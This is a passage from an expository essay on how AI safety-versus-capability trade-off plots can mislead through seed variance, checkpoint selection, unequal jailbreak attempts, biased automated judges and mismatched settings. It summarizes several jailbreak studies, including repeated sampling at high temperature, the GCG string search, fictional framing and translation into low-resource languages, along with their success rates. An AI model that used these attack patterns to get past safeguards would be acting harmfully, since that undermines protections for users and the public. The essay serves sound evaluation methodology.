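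The assumed correlation makes a large difference, because variants with nearly identical errors differ little by chance. In the scenarios Yang and Chen considered, 27 correlated variants required the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones.

It is also easy to use the wrong correlation. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on two benchmarks, MMLU with 14,042 questions and GSM8K with 1,319. Across all the questions, the variants' results had a correlation of about 0.90. But the leaderboard's method weights the benchmarks equally, which gives chance results on the shorter GSM8K much more influence, and the correlation between the variants' overall scores was only 0.46. The factor √(1 − ρ) in the formula for the expected excess is 0.32 for a correlation of 0.90 and 0.73 for 0.46, so using 0.90 would hide more than half of the bias. However, the right figure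 depends on how one models chance. When Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, the correlation between overall scores rose to 0.92.

Yang and Chen then examined 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that one developer's model was better than another's directly below it. In 391 of them, the lead was not statistically significant even if the developer had tested only one variant. The median lead was about a sixth of its standard error. Sampling error alone undermines these claims, so the number of hidden variants hardly matters. It does matter for the model in first place, whose lead was 2.6 standard errors. With 27 hidden variants, that lead remains significant only if the correlation is at least 0.69, or 0.85 under more cautious assumptions. Two models aren't necessarily equally good when the lead isn't significant, but if their points are very close together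 on a trade-off plot, the scores may not be precise enough to show which one dominates the other.

### How much safety scores vary between training runs

There are fewer measurements for safety, and most come from small models. They show that repeating the same training can change a safety score by several points.

The largest of these studies, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), compared 150 models with a billion parameters each. The models came from 25 recipes for the pretraining data, with three pretraining runs per recipe and two separate safety-training runs per pretrained model. Only the seed changed between repetitions. Each model responded to more than 3,000 disguised harmful requests 20 times, so sampling error was small. Even so, the share of requests that a single model failed to refuse typically differed from its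 recipe's average by 3.4 percentage points. Averaging over three pretraining runs reduced this to 2.0 points. Comparing two recipes using one model from each gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged by the averages of all six models per recipe.

Unlike sampling error, this variation reflects real differences between the models. A developer that trained ten such models and released the safest would improve on the average by about 1.54 × 3.4, or 5.3 points, and users of that model would benefit. But the improvement would not be evidence that the training method is better, since another run of the same method would, on average, lose all of it. A plot can therefore use the best run to show that a product is safe, but needs the average of several runs and the spread between them to show that a method is good.

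Large developers probably can't choose among many pretraining runs, because each one is expensive. They can repeat the later training more cheaply, but it accounted for only 19% of the variation between models in this study, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 49% for the recipe. The exact figures are uncertain because the automated judge missed many refusals.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned each of two small models five times on harmless instructions, using different seeds, and saved a checkpoint after every pass through the data. They tested the checkpoints on 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. If the seeds made no difference and the errors were independent, five tests of this size would span about 4.6 points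 on average, so the 9-point gap is larger than sampling error would normally produce. But this gap was itself selected as the widest among many comparisons.

Some variation comes from the random choice of words in each answer. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the decision to refuse or comply flipped 19.4% of the time at a common randomness setting and 7.8% at the lowest. Flips in opposite directions partly cancel out over hundreds of prompts, so the average score varies much less.

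Chance differences between runs don't cancel out when there are few prompts. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) ran the same defence twice with identical settings and found that one measure of harm differed by eight points and the refusal rate by 20. The refusal rate came from ten prompts, so 20 points amounted to two answers. The paper acknowledges that several of the differences between the methods it compares are about as large as these. Repeating the experiment could easily make its points change places on a trade-off plot.

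### One point above a line of trade-offs

A developer can also use these plots more boldly, to show that its older versions fall along a line on which safer versions are less capable, and that its new version lies above that line. Variation between training runs affects this comparison too.

Plaut (2026) found such a line in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. He studied agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or medical records. Safety meant avoiding harm while carrying out mostly legitimate requests. For example, when someone asks an agent to raise a patient's dose without saying by how much, a safe agent checks instead of guessing. Plaut trained four open models, with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, on pairs of better and worse attempts at such tasks. He trained them for safety, for helpfulness, for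 one after the other in either order, or for both at once, at two training strengths. He then plotted how much each version's safety and helpfulness had changed from those of its original model.

The changes fell roughly along one descending line, which accounted for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training for both goals at once produced another point on the same line. Points exactly on such a line would all be on the frontier, so only a version reliably above it is an advance.

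A single point above the line is weak evidence that a version has special merit, because an R² of 0.77 leaves considerable scatter. The standard deviation around the line is √(1 − 0.77), or 0.48, of the total standard deviation. Plaut's design gives forty combinations of model, training sequence and strength. If the scatter is random and normally distributed, the highest of forty points will lie on average about 2.16 standard deviations of the scatter above the line, even if no version has any special merit. That is about one standard deviation of the original scores. Each point was averaged over three seeds and two automated judges, so a developer's plot with one run per point would probably show more scatter.

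The evidence would be stronger if a version stayed above the line when its developer repeated the training with new seeds and tested it on new tasks. Such models are possible, since GPT-5.1 scored well on both safety and helpfulness in the same tests. Plaut doesn't claim that the line holds generally. It describes four fairly small models, one training method and one benchmark. He also had much less data for training on both goals at once, which may be why that training did no better.

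### Choosing a checkpoint fairly

A developer can reasonably release its best checkpoint, but using the same results to choose the checkpoint and report its score makes that score biased. If the developer chooses on one set of prompts and reports the score on another, luck in the first set doesn't carry over. The choice then doesn't bias the reported score, however many checkpoints the developer compared.

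*Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) follows this procedure. It compared checkpoints on 150 items, chose the one after 100 training steps, and only then tested it on 945 other items. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, fixed its selection rule to avoid hand-picking. It selected the checkpoint using newly generated questions, none of which appeared in the final benchmarks. For a trade-off plot, the rule has to cover both axes. A developer might decide in advance to take the most capable checkpoint whose attack success rate on the validation prompts is below 5%.

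Some safety papers use the same tasks to choose a checkpoint and to report its score. *SafeBranch* (2026), which trains agents to avoid dangerous actions in simulated surroundings, discloses that it chose each method's checkpoint on the 32 tasks used for its main results. With 32 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 8.8 percentage points. If five checkpoints were equally good and their scores had a correlation of 0.5, picking the highest-scoring one would inflate the reported score by about 7 points on average. Since every method's checkpoint was chosen this way, the comparison between methods may be less distorted than the scores themselves. There was good reason to select a checkpoint, because safety did not rise steadily during training and some methods became much worse at their tasks when trained for too long.

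Choosing a checkpoint on the test data doesn't always do harm. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), which describes a program that detects jailbreaks and other unwanted text, compared the checkpoint that scored best on the test data with the one that separate validation data would have selected. On five tests, their scores differed by at most 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) repeatedly chose a checkpoint on some of its prompts and scored it on the rest, and found no inflation in its reported results. Choosing on the test data should do little harm when the test is large or one checkpoint is clearly better than the others, because luck then seldom determines which one scores best.

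A reader can ask the developer how many checkpoints it compared, on which data, and how much the scores varied between seeds. The most direct check is to test the same checkpoint again on new prompts of the same kind. If part of its score was luck, the new result will tend to be worse, by roughly the amount the formula predicts.

### When the tested version is not the released one

Even a fairly chosen checkpoint is of little use to customers if the developer releases a different version. Safety tests take time, and the developer may keep training the model while they run. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on Chatbot Arena's public leaderboard was the one customers could use.

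The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition of a report in which a panel of experts grades AI companies on their safety practices. For an earlier edition, the institute recorded that companies had run their final tests for biological and chemical risks on the released versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and GLM-4.6. The entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and Qwen3-Max contain no such statement, though those companies may still have run these tests on the released versions.

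The tested and released versions can differ for innocent reasons, for instance because the developer fixed a bug after the tests. The difference can also make a plot too pessimistic, if the last changes before release made the model safer. Either way, the caption should state the exact version behind each point, the date of the test, and whether customers can use that version. If they can't, the developer should either rerun the tests on the released model or label the point as a research version.

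## Measuring different points under different settings

A developer can choose its benchmarks, rival models, axes and checkpoint fairly and still test its own model under easier conditions than the rival models. Each score on a trade-off plot depends on both the model and the evaluation setting, which is everything else that affects the score.

Suppose M's developer tests M behind a filter, a separate program that blocks dangerous requests and answers. If the filter stops 60% of the attacks that would have succeeded, M's attack success rate falls from 10% to 4%. R's rate is 8%, so M joins the K1 frontier, provided the filter doesn't lower M's K1 score. But if the same filter worked equally well on R, it would lower R's rate to 3.2%, and R would still dominate M.

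Many other settings can move a point:

| Setting | Possible effect on the safety score | Possible effect on the capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tries | An attack has more chances to succeed | The score rises if the best answer counts |
| Sampling temperature (how randomly the model picks words) | Rare harmful answers can become more common | The model may make more mistakes |
| System prompt (standing instructions from the developer) | Cautious instructions can prevent harmful answers | They can also prevent useful ones |
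| Reasoning effort | Longer reasoning can help the model recognise an attack | Scores on hard problems usually rise |
| Tools, such as web search | Attackers can hide instructions in what the tools return | The model can look up or calculate answers |
| Outside filters | They block some attacks | They may block some harmless tasks |
| Judge | Judges disagree about what is harmful | Judges disagree about the quality of written answers |

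A score copied from another paper depends on all of that paper's choices.

### Unequal numbers of tries

Researchers often count a harmful request as fulfilled if any of several tries succeeds. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and K tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so:

chance that at least one of K tries succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^K

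If p is 1%, the chance is 10% with 10 tries, 63% with 100 and 98% with 392.

The number 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. Huang and colleagues introduced an attack that sends a model the same harmful request many times while varying how randomly the model picks its words. On a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, they reported success rates of 0.89 for this attack and 0.31 for GCG, the string-searching attack. But their attack collected 392 answers to each request, eight under each of 49 configurations, and a scoring program passed the most harmful-looking one to the judge. GCG searched for 500 steps and then made a single attempt.

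Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such a comparison lacks conceptual coherence because the scores estimate quantities that it doesn't make sense to compare. The 0.89 roughly estimates how often at least one of 392 answers is harmful, while the 0.31 estimates how often a single answer is. The researchers suggest also giving GCG 392 tries, using different strings from its search. The repeated requests might still do better, but the published numbers can't show that.

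They also tested whether the configurations made the models less safe. They collected 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests under each configuration, from two Llama 2 models. The success rate of a single try stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. However, the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. Raising the temperature made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave others that had almost never succeeded a small chance on each try, which is often enough for at least one success in 49.

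A reader can't convert a one-try success rate into a many-try rate without knowing how the successes are spread over the requests. Suppose one model always fulfils 10 of 100 harmful requests and never fulfils the other 90, while another has a 10% chance of fulfilling each request on each try. Both have a one-try rate of 10%. With 49 tries per request, the first model's rate is still 10%, but the second's is 99.4%.

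If tries are independent, applying the formula to the average one-try rate gives the highest possible many-try rate. In the running example, if R's tester allows two tries per request and M's tester allows one, R's rate changes from 8% to somewhere between 8% and 15.4%. If it is above 10%, M is on the K1 frontier.

A jailbreak can also look more powerful than it is if it gets more tries than the baseline. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, each with about 50 tries, with a baseline of undisguised requests that had one try each. On a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the baseline succeeded 31% of the time and the best jailbreak 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the undisguised requests 50 tries at a high temperature, the success rate reached 83%. They used a different judge, so the two studies' results aren't exactly comparable, but most of the other jailbreaks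 in Chu and colleagues' study had scored below 60%.

The high temperature isn't essential. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to the same kind of Llama 2 model at the default temperature of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. The model fulfilled none of the requests with one try each, but half with 100 tries each, according to a language model that judged the answers.

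Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna, another small model. One attack rewrites the request and could collect up to 25 answers. The other wraps the request in a fictional story and could collect only one. Rewriting led by 32 percentage points, but it trailed by 50 points when both attacks could collect at most five answers. The change in the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal, because the researchers also cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one. They add that some attacks do much more computation per answer, so attacks with equal numbers of answers may still differ in effort.

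The right number of tries depends on the attacker a developer is worried about. A company that bans accounts after a few suspicious requests can reasonably test only a few tries, but someone who has downloaded a model can try thousands of times. Developers can also report results at several attacker budgets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does this for worst-case resistance to jailbreaks, and warns that the results vary more at high budgets because both the model and the judge have to get every case right.

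### Judges that make different mistakes about different models

Even when two scores estimate comparable quantities, they may estimate them badly. The second requirement, which Chouldechova and colleagues call measurement validity, is that each score measures what it is supposed to measure. Scores from a biased judge, for example, violate this requirement.

Let α be a model's true attack success rate. The judge's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of harmful answers that it correctly labels harmful. Its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly labels harmful. Harmful answers make up a share α of the total and harmless ones 1 − α, so:

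expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that are equally safe, each with a true rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, but it makes different kinds of mistakes:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's true positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's false positive rate | 16% | 30% |
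| Expected measured rate | 46% | 60% |

On a plot, A would look 14 points safer than B. Using the same judge for both systems doesn't prevent this, and neither does checking that the judge is equally accurate on both.

If the error rates are known, solving the formula for α removes the bias:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 for A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 for B. To estimate the judge's error rates, the tester needs people to check a sample of answers from each model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreaking studies rarely report a judge's performance separately for each model.

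False positives matter most for very safe models. If a model's true rate is 1% and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, the measured rate is 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the apparent successes are mistakes by the judge. Repeated tries make this worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to fulfil 63% of requests after 100 tries. This may partly explain why Nguyen and colleagues' results for 100 tries depended so much on the judge. A simple program that looked for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as fulfilled, while the language model counted half.

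Changing the judge can also reverse which of two models looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when judged by fixed rules, but 64% and 36% when judged by ChatGPT. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the more capable model, so on a trade-off plot it would beat Haiku on both axes with ChatGPT as the judge, but only on capability with the fixed rules.

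Nguyen and colleagues' table contains a larger reversal. Under the rewriting attack, Vicuna scored 98% and Qwen3-8B scored 100% when judged by the phrase-matching program, so Vicuna looked slightly safer. When judged by the language model, they scored 64% and 4%, so Qwen3-8B looked much safer.

Phrase matching is a poor test of harm because an answer can avoid every refusal phrase without being harmful. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, the attack's success rate was 96.0% when measured by phrase matching and 2.7% when measured by the language model. They read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. But they had no human labels for most answers, so they can't say how accurate the language model was.

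Developers' own tests have the same problem. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. In one jailbreak test, OpenAI (2025) used 60 harmful questions in about 20 variations each. An automated grader scored Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI's researchers concluded that most of this gap came from grader errors. The grader made mistakes about every model, but more often about the Claude models.

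In one example, the user posed as a landlord who wanted to turn away families and disabled people without saying so. The grader marked Sonnet 4's outright refusal as safe. It marked Opus 4's answer as a failure, although Opus 4 had listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants and told the user to apply them to everyone. A model that tends to redirect people instead of refusing will look less safe under such a grader. OpenAI's conclusion is fairly credible because it removes an apparent advantage of the company's own models, though OpenAI didn't publish corrected scores for all the answers.

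The choice of requests can undermine validity too. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests that Chu and colleagues had classed as forbidden political activity under OpenAI's policy. They found that the policy clearly forbids answering one and clearly allows answering two, and that the other seven are borderline. A model that answers the two allowed requests gets a worse safety score even though it is following the policy.

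### How much uncertainty comes from the judge

Messing measured how much a safety score depends on the choice of judge. He used AILuminate, a benchmark that checks whether answers cross safety lines in 12 areas, such as hate speech and self-harm. His sample had 141 items, each a prompt with an answer from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek Chat v3.1 or Grok 4.1 Fast. Three language models judged the items repeatedly, under five wordings of the judging instructions. He then estimated how much each source of variation contributes to the variance of the average score:

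| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Some judges are stricter than others | 43.8% |
| Items in the same category differ | 20.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular items | 16.7% |
| Judges react differently to the wording | 12.4% |
| Everything else | 6.3% |

The judges rated 94% of the answers as safe and disagreed mostly about the rest. The three judge-related sources still accounted for 68% to 83% of the variance when any one judge was left out, so a single odd judge can't explain the result.

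An ordinary standard error counts only the variation between items. In Messing's tests of safety and political ideology, a standard error that also counted variation between judges and wordings was 2.1 to 3.3 times as large. If M's rate of 10% came from 300 prompts, the usual 95% margin would be 3.4 points either way. With Messing's ratios, it would be between 7 and 11 points, and M's two-point gap to R would be very weak evidence of a real difference.

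Using more judges and wordings narrows the margin. In Messing's projections, three judges and three wordings reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of one judge and one wording. Using all five wordings and eight repetitions raised the cost to 120 times that baseline but reduced the error by only another 5%.

These figures don't directly measure the uncertainty in comparisons between models. If one judge scores every model equally strictly, its strictness shifts every point in the same direction and usually doesn't change which models are on the frontier. A judge that is stricter with some models than with others could reorder them, but Messing's analysis doesn't separate out that effect. The 43.8% matters most when different judges scored different points, which is likely when a developer copies its rivals' scores from their reports.

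The sample is small. Messing also discloses that MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid his salary for this work, but this funding doesn't seem a strong reason to doubt a finding that makes the benchmark's scores look less certain.

### System prompts, tools and scoring rules

A system prompt can make a model look safer without any change to the model. OpenAI tests whether its coding models finish a task without overwriting a user's files. It tested and released the models in earlier system cards with extra instructions to be cautious, but trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them. GPT-5.5 avoided overwriting in 88% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 83%. If GPT-5.5 was tested with those instructions, they may explain some of the gap, and the comparison would be fair for the products but not for the models alone.

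When a model uses tools, its safety score depends on how attackers can reach it. In OpenAI's prompt injection tests, GPT-5.2 Thinking resisted 97.1% of attacks through connectors, which link a model to services such as email, but only 56.8% of attacks through search and function calls. The search and function-call attacks were also stronger, so the tools don't explain the whole difference. A plot that used the connector score for one model and the search score for another would compare the models on different tests.

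More reasoning doesn't always improve safety. In another of OpenAI's tests, the model had to act as a mathematics tutor and not reveal the answer, however hard the user argued. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning switched off did better than the larger Claude Opus 4 with reasoning switched on. A plot that labels a point only "Claude Sonnet 4" omits the reasoning setting, which may affect the point's position.

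The capability axis has such settings too. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, tends to give longer answers higher scores because they are more likely to include something the graders are looking for. GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6, but GPT-5.1's answers were more than twice as long. After OpenAI corrected for length, GPT-5.1 scored 50.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0. Someone making a plot could easily use one model's raw score and another's corrected score by mistake, especially if the scores came from different reports.

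### Scores copied from other papers

Testing every rival is expensive, so developers often copy published scores. These scores can differ greatly even for the same model. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered 31% of Chu and colleagues' undisguised requests on the first try, and none of Nguyen and colleagues' 50. The two groups used different requests and judges. If a developer copied the 31% for Llama 2 and tested its own model on Nguyen and colleagues' requests, the comparison would reveal little about either model.

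Scores from benchmarks with the same name may not be comparable either. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI used a version of StrongREJECT from which it had removed every example that all its models handled safely, because the scores had become too high to distinguish the models. Removing these examples makes the test more useful but also lowers the scores. For example, a model that fails 20 of 1,000 examples scores 98%. If the developer removes 800 examples that its models always pass, the same 20 failures give a score of 90%.

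The filtered test can also favour a competitor. If another company's model fails some of the 800 removed examples, those failures no longer count against it.

The GPT-5.6 card warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that readers generally shouldn't compare its scores directly with any outside its tables. OpenAI retests the latest versions of its older models for each new card, so even the scores for GPT-5.5 may differ slightly from those published at its launch. Copying a score is safest when the two tests used the same prompts, judge and number of tries, and gave similar results for a few models included in both.

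### Bare models and filtered systems on one plot

Meta's 2024 trade-off plot for Llama 3 marks one difference in settings by using different symbols for bare models and whole systems with filters. One axis shows the violation rate, which is how often a model's answers break the safety rules, and the other shows over-refusal. Each point shows a model's results on one of Meta's internal benchmarks, which cover abilities such as working in several languages, using search and reading long documents.

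The symbols are useful because the plot mixes both kinds. Meta tested its largest Llama 3 model with and without Llama Guard, a filter it also publishes. Two of the three competitors were complete systems that Meta accessed over the internet, and the third was an open model that Meta ran itself. As Meta had expected, the systems broke the rules less often but refused more harmless requests. Without the symbols, readers might have attributed the filters' effects to the models.

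In its text, Meta also compared systems of the same kind, matching Llama 3 plus its filter against the two complete systems and Llama 3 alone against the open competitor. It acknowledged that Llama 3 alone broke the rules less often than the competitor but refused more harmless requests.

Meta didn't name the competitors because the benchmarks were internal, so outsiders couldn't reproduce the numbers. That may be a good reason not to embarrass a competitor with results it can't check. But if Meta had named them, other researchers could at least have tested the same systems on public prompts.

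The symbol for a whole system also covers products that may differ greatly. Meta knew how it had configured its own filter, but readers have no information about the filters of the two competing systems. Each point represents one benchmark, so an unlabelled point in a bad position could reflect a less safe model or a harder benchmark. Not every benchmark included both competitors, and for search, Meta compared Llama 3 with only one of them.

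Meta's data don't fully support its claim that Llama 3 was "Pareto-better" than a competitor on both violations and false refusals in two tests with very long inputs. For one of those tests, Meta had no set of harmless requests, so it didn't measure false refusals.

### Points that describe no usable system

Sometimes a point's safety score and capability score come from different configurations of a model. Suppose M's developer has a cautious system prompt that lowers M's attack success rate from 10% to 6% but also lowers its K1 score from 84 to 79. With the prompt, M is dominated by Q, which is at 4% and 80. Without the prompt, M is dominated by R. But if the developer plots the safety score with the prompt and the capability score without it, M appears at 6% and 84, where no model dominates it, even though no customer can get both of these correct scores from the same configuration.

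This can easily happen when separate teams measure safety and capability. The safety team tests the product with its usual protections, while the capability team switches them off because they interfere with the tasks. Someone later combines the two spreadsheets.

Readers could make the same mistake with a comparison table for GPT-6 Astra. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI took some of the table's Claude scores from Anthropic's Mythos rather than Fable 5.1, the version available to the public. Both run the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safety classifiers (programs that detect dangerous content) switched on. A footnote discloses this.

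That choice is defensible for a table of capabilities, since classifiers could block some of the cybersecurity tasks and hide what the model can do. But anyone who paired those scores with Fable 5.1's attack success rate would be plotting a system that combines one version's skills with the other's protections. This error would make Claude look better than it should, so the maker of a table doesn't always benefit from such errors.

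Developers also reuse safety results for related configurations. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers a "pro" setting in which GPT-5 Thinking does more computation in parallel before it answers. OpenAI didn't rerun its safety tests in that setting because it considered the results for ordinary GPT-5 Thinking "strong proxies". That is plausible, as the underlying model is the same. But a plot of the pro setting's capability against the ordinary setting's safety would rest on an untested assumption, so it should label the safety score as coming from the ordinary setting.

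### The same setting or each model's best

Testing every model under the same settings prevents a developer from giving only its own model a filter or a helpful prompt, and it makes differences easier to attribute to the models. Independent testers who run every model under one protocol have these advantages.

But identical settings aren't always possible. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes three tests of harmful requests: without a jailbreak, with one in the user's message, and with one in the system prompt. xAI skipped the third for the web version of Grok 4 because its users can't write their own system prompts. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that Anthropic left OpenAI's o3-pro out of the 2025 exchange because it didn't work with the interface that Anthropic's testing software supports best.

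Identical settings can also be unfair. A system prompt written for one company's models may confuse another's, and "high" reasoning effort can mean very different amounts of computation. In OpenAI's tests of conflicting instructions, testers found conversations by probing particular OpenAI models for weaknesses, then replayed them word for word to the Claude models. The test therefore covered weaknesses already found in OpenAI's models but not those peculiar to Claude. The Claude models did well, which OpenAI partly expected for this reason.

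Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using the same procedure is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. For example, giving two versions of a model the same benchmark can be misleading if the newer one saw the questions during training. A company that measures toxic speech in Canada, on the other hand, needs different prompts in English and French, though it should define toxic speech the same way for both.

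The alternative is to test each model at its best. This suits buyers, who will normally try to get the most out of whatever they choose. But a developer knows its own model better and will probably spend more time tuning it, as researchers do with their own methods. OpenAI gave its familiarity with its own models as one reason it wasn't aiming for exact comparisons with Claude. Choosing the best of many settings after seeing the scores also selects for luck, as choosing the best checkpoint does.

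The "best" setting is also ambiguous on a plot with two axes, because the setting that makes M safest may not be the one that makes it most capable. If the two settings differ, measuring safety under one and capability under the other produces a point that describes no usable system.

The better approach depends on the claim. To show that a training method makes models safer, a developer should test the models without filters or default instructions, using the same settings, judge and number of tries for each. To show that a product offers the best trade-off, it should test each product as customers normally receive it, with filters and default instructions, and measure both safety and capability on that version. When testing attacks, it is usually better to spend equal effort on each model than to send identical messages, since a real attacker would adapt to the model.

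Instead of choosing a single setting, a developer can test a model at several and plot the results as a curve. The GPT-5.6 card does this for capability, showing how performance changes with reasoning effort. For a trade-off plot, the developer would also need to run the safety tests at each effort level. Readers could then see whether M is ahead of R at every level or only at one.

Disclosure matters under either approach. OpenAI stated that both companies had relaxed some external safeguards, that it had reached the Claude models through a public interface, and that it had usually left their reasoning on and labelled the results where reasoning was off. It also left out tests that relied on a type of message the two companies structure differently, and cautioned against sweeping conclusions.

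A developer comparing a new model with its own previous one has less excuse for unequal settings, because it controls both. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, for example, reports a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol in handling unsafe requests and avoiding needless refusals. To check such a claim, a reader needs to know whether both models were tested with the same prompts, reasoning effort, filters and judge.

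On a plot with many companies' models, the caption or a linked table should give these details for every point, along with the number of tries and the source of any copied score. If the settings differ, it is usually most useful to retest the two models whose comparison decides the claim. In the running example, testing just M and R under the same settings would show whether M belongs on the K1 frontier.

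## Testing a plot by redrawing it

A reader who doubts a plot can redraw it with other choices and check whether the claim still holds. In the running example, M's developer can put benchmark K1, K2 or K3 on the capability axis, and can include or omit R. It can plot M's final checkpoint, with an attack success rate of 10%, or the alternative checkpoint, with 7%. It can give the rivals one try per harmful request or ten, while M always gets one. These choices give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 plots, and M is on the frontier in 22 of them. For each combination of the other three choices, the table shows the number of benchmarks, out of three, for which M is on the frontier.

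| M's checkpoint | Tries for the rivals | R included | R left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final | 1 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Final | 10 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Alternative | 1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Alternative | 10 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

If the developer releases the final checkpoint, the only fair plots among the 24 are the three that include R, use that checkpoint and give every model one try. M is on the frontier in the K2 plot but not in the K1 or K3 plots.

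The rows with ten tries assume that tries are independent and equally likely to succeed on every prompt. Under that assumption, the rivals' rates rise to 18% for P, 34% for Q, 57% for R and 89% for S. M, still at 10%, becomes the safest model on the chart, so it is on the frontier whatever its capability score. If each prompt instead always succeeded or always failed, extra tries would not raise the rates, and M would be on the frontier in 20 of the 24 plots.

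Drawing each plot on both a linear and a logarithmic scale would double the number of plots to 48. M would be on the frontier in 44 of them, since the scale doesn't affect which models are on the frontier.

Any one of the three unfair choices is enough to put M on the frontier on every benchmark, so correcting only one may not reveal the problem. For example, if a plot leaves out R and also gives the rivals ten tries, a reader who adds R at its ten-try rate will still find M on the frontier. The reader has to correct both choices.

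### Multiverse analysis

Redrawing a result under many combinations of choices is called multiverse analysis. A related method, specification-curve analysis, plots all the results on one chart in order of size. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) introduced multiverse analysis in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, using two psychology studies of whether women's fertility affects their religious and political attitudes.

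The original researchers had to decide which days of the menstrual cycle counted as fertile, who counted as single, and whom to exclude. Steegen and colleagues listed other reasonable options for each decision, mostly from the same researchers' earlier papers. For the first study this gave 180 combinations. They dropped 60 as inconsistent and repeated the analysis on each of the remaining 120 versions of the data. The published result on religiosity had been statistically significant (p = 0.012), but only 7 of the 120 versions gave a significant result, and about 6 would be expected if there were no effect.

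In the second study, the effect on religiosity was significant in 88 of 210 versions of the analysis. For social attitudes, whether the effect was significant depended heavily on how the researchers classified women who were "dating or involved with only one partner". It was nearly always significant if those women counted as single, and not significant if they counted as in a relationship. A multiverse analysis can therefore show how often a result holds and which choice it depends on.

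To apply the method to a trade-off plot, a developer would:

1. list the defensible options for each choice, such as several capability benchmarks or several judges;
2. drop combinations that describe no usable system, such as one version's safety score with another's capability score;
3. redraw the plot under every remaining combination;
4. report how often the claim holds and which choices change the answer.

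The method's main weakness is that someone has to decide which options are defensible. In the running example, a developer who put all 24 plots on the list could report that M is on the frontier in 92% of them. Steegen and colleagues admit that the method is "inherently subjective". They also say that where one option is clearly the most appropriate, variation across the others is uninformative. Equal numbers of tries are clearly better than unequal ones, so plots with unequal numbers don't belong on the list. The choice among K1, K2 and K3 is harder to settle. *Multicurious* (Short and colleagues, 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis, says that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis, and the same is probably true of most choices of benchmark.

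The count isn't a probability, even if the list is fair. If the developer added a near-copy of K2, M's count would rise from one in three to two in four. It is more informative to say that M is on the frontier for K2 and off it for K1 and K3.

Fixing the choices before the tests stops a developer from picking the most flattering plot afterwards, but it doesn't replace this analysis. As Steegen and colleagues point out, the result still comes from a single combination of choices, so it doesn't show whether another reasonable combination would have reversed it.

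### How often a change of model or prompt changes the conclusion

The largest test of this kind on language models comes from social science, where researchers increasingly use these models to label texts. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, using 18 models and at least five prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each one with the original labels, mostly from people, and again with each set of model labels, and compared the conclusions.

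A safety comparison has the same form. "M is safer than R" means that a judge labels a smaller share of M's answers than of R's as harmful.

With the best models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. This figure is the average of two error rates. When there was no real difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one in 26.3% of cases. When there was a real difference, the labels missed it in 31.7% of cases and reversed it in only 4.3%, for a total of 36.0%.

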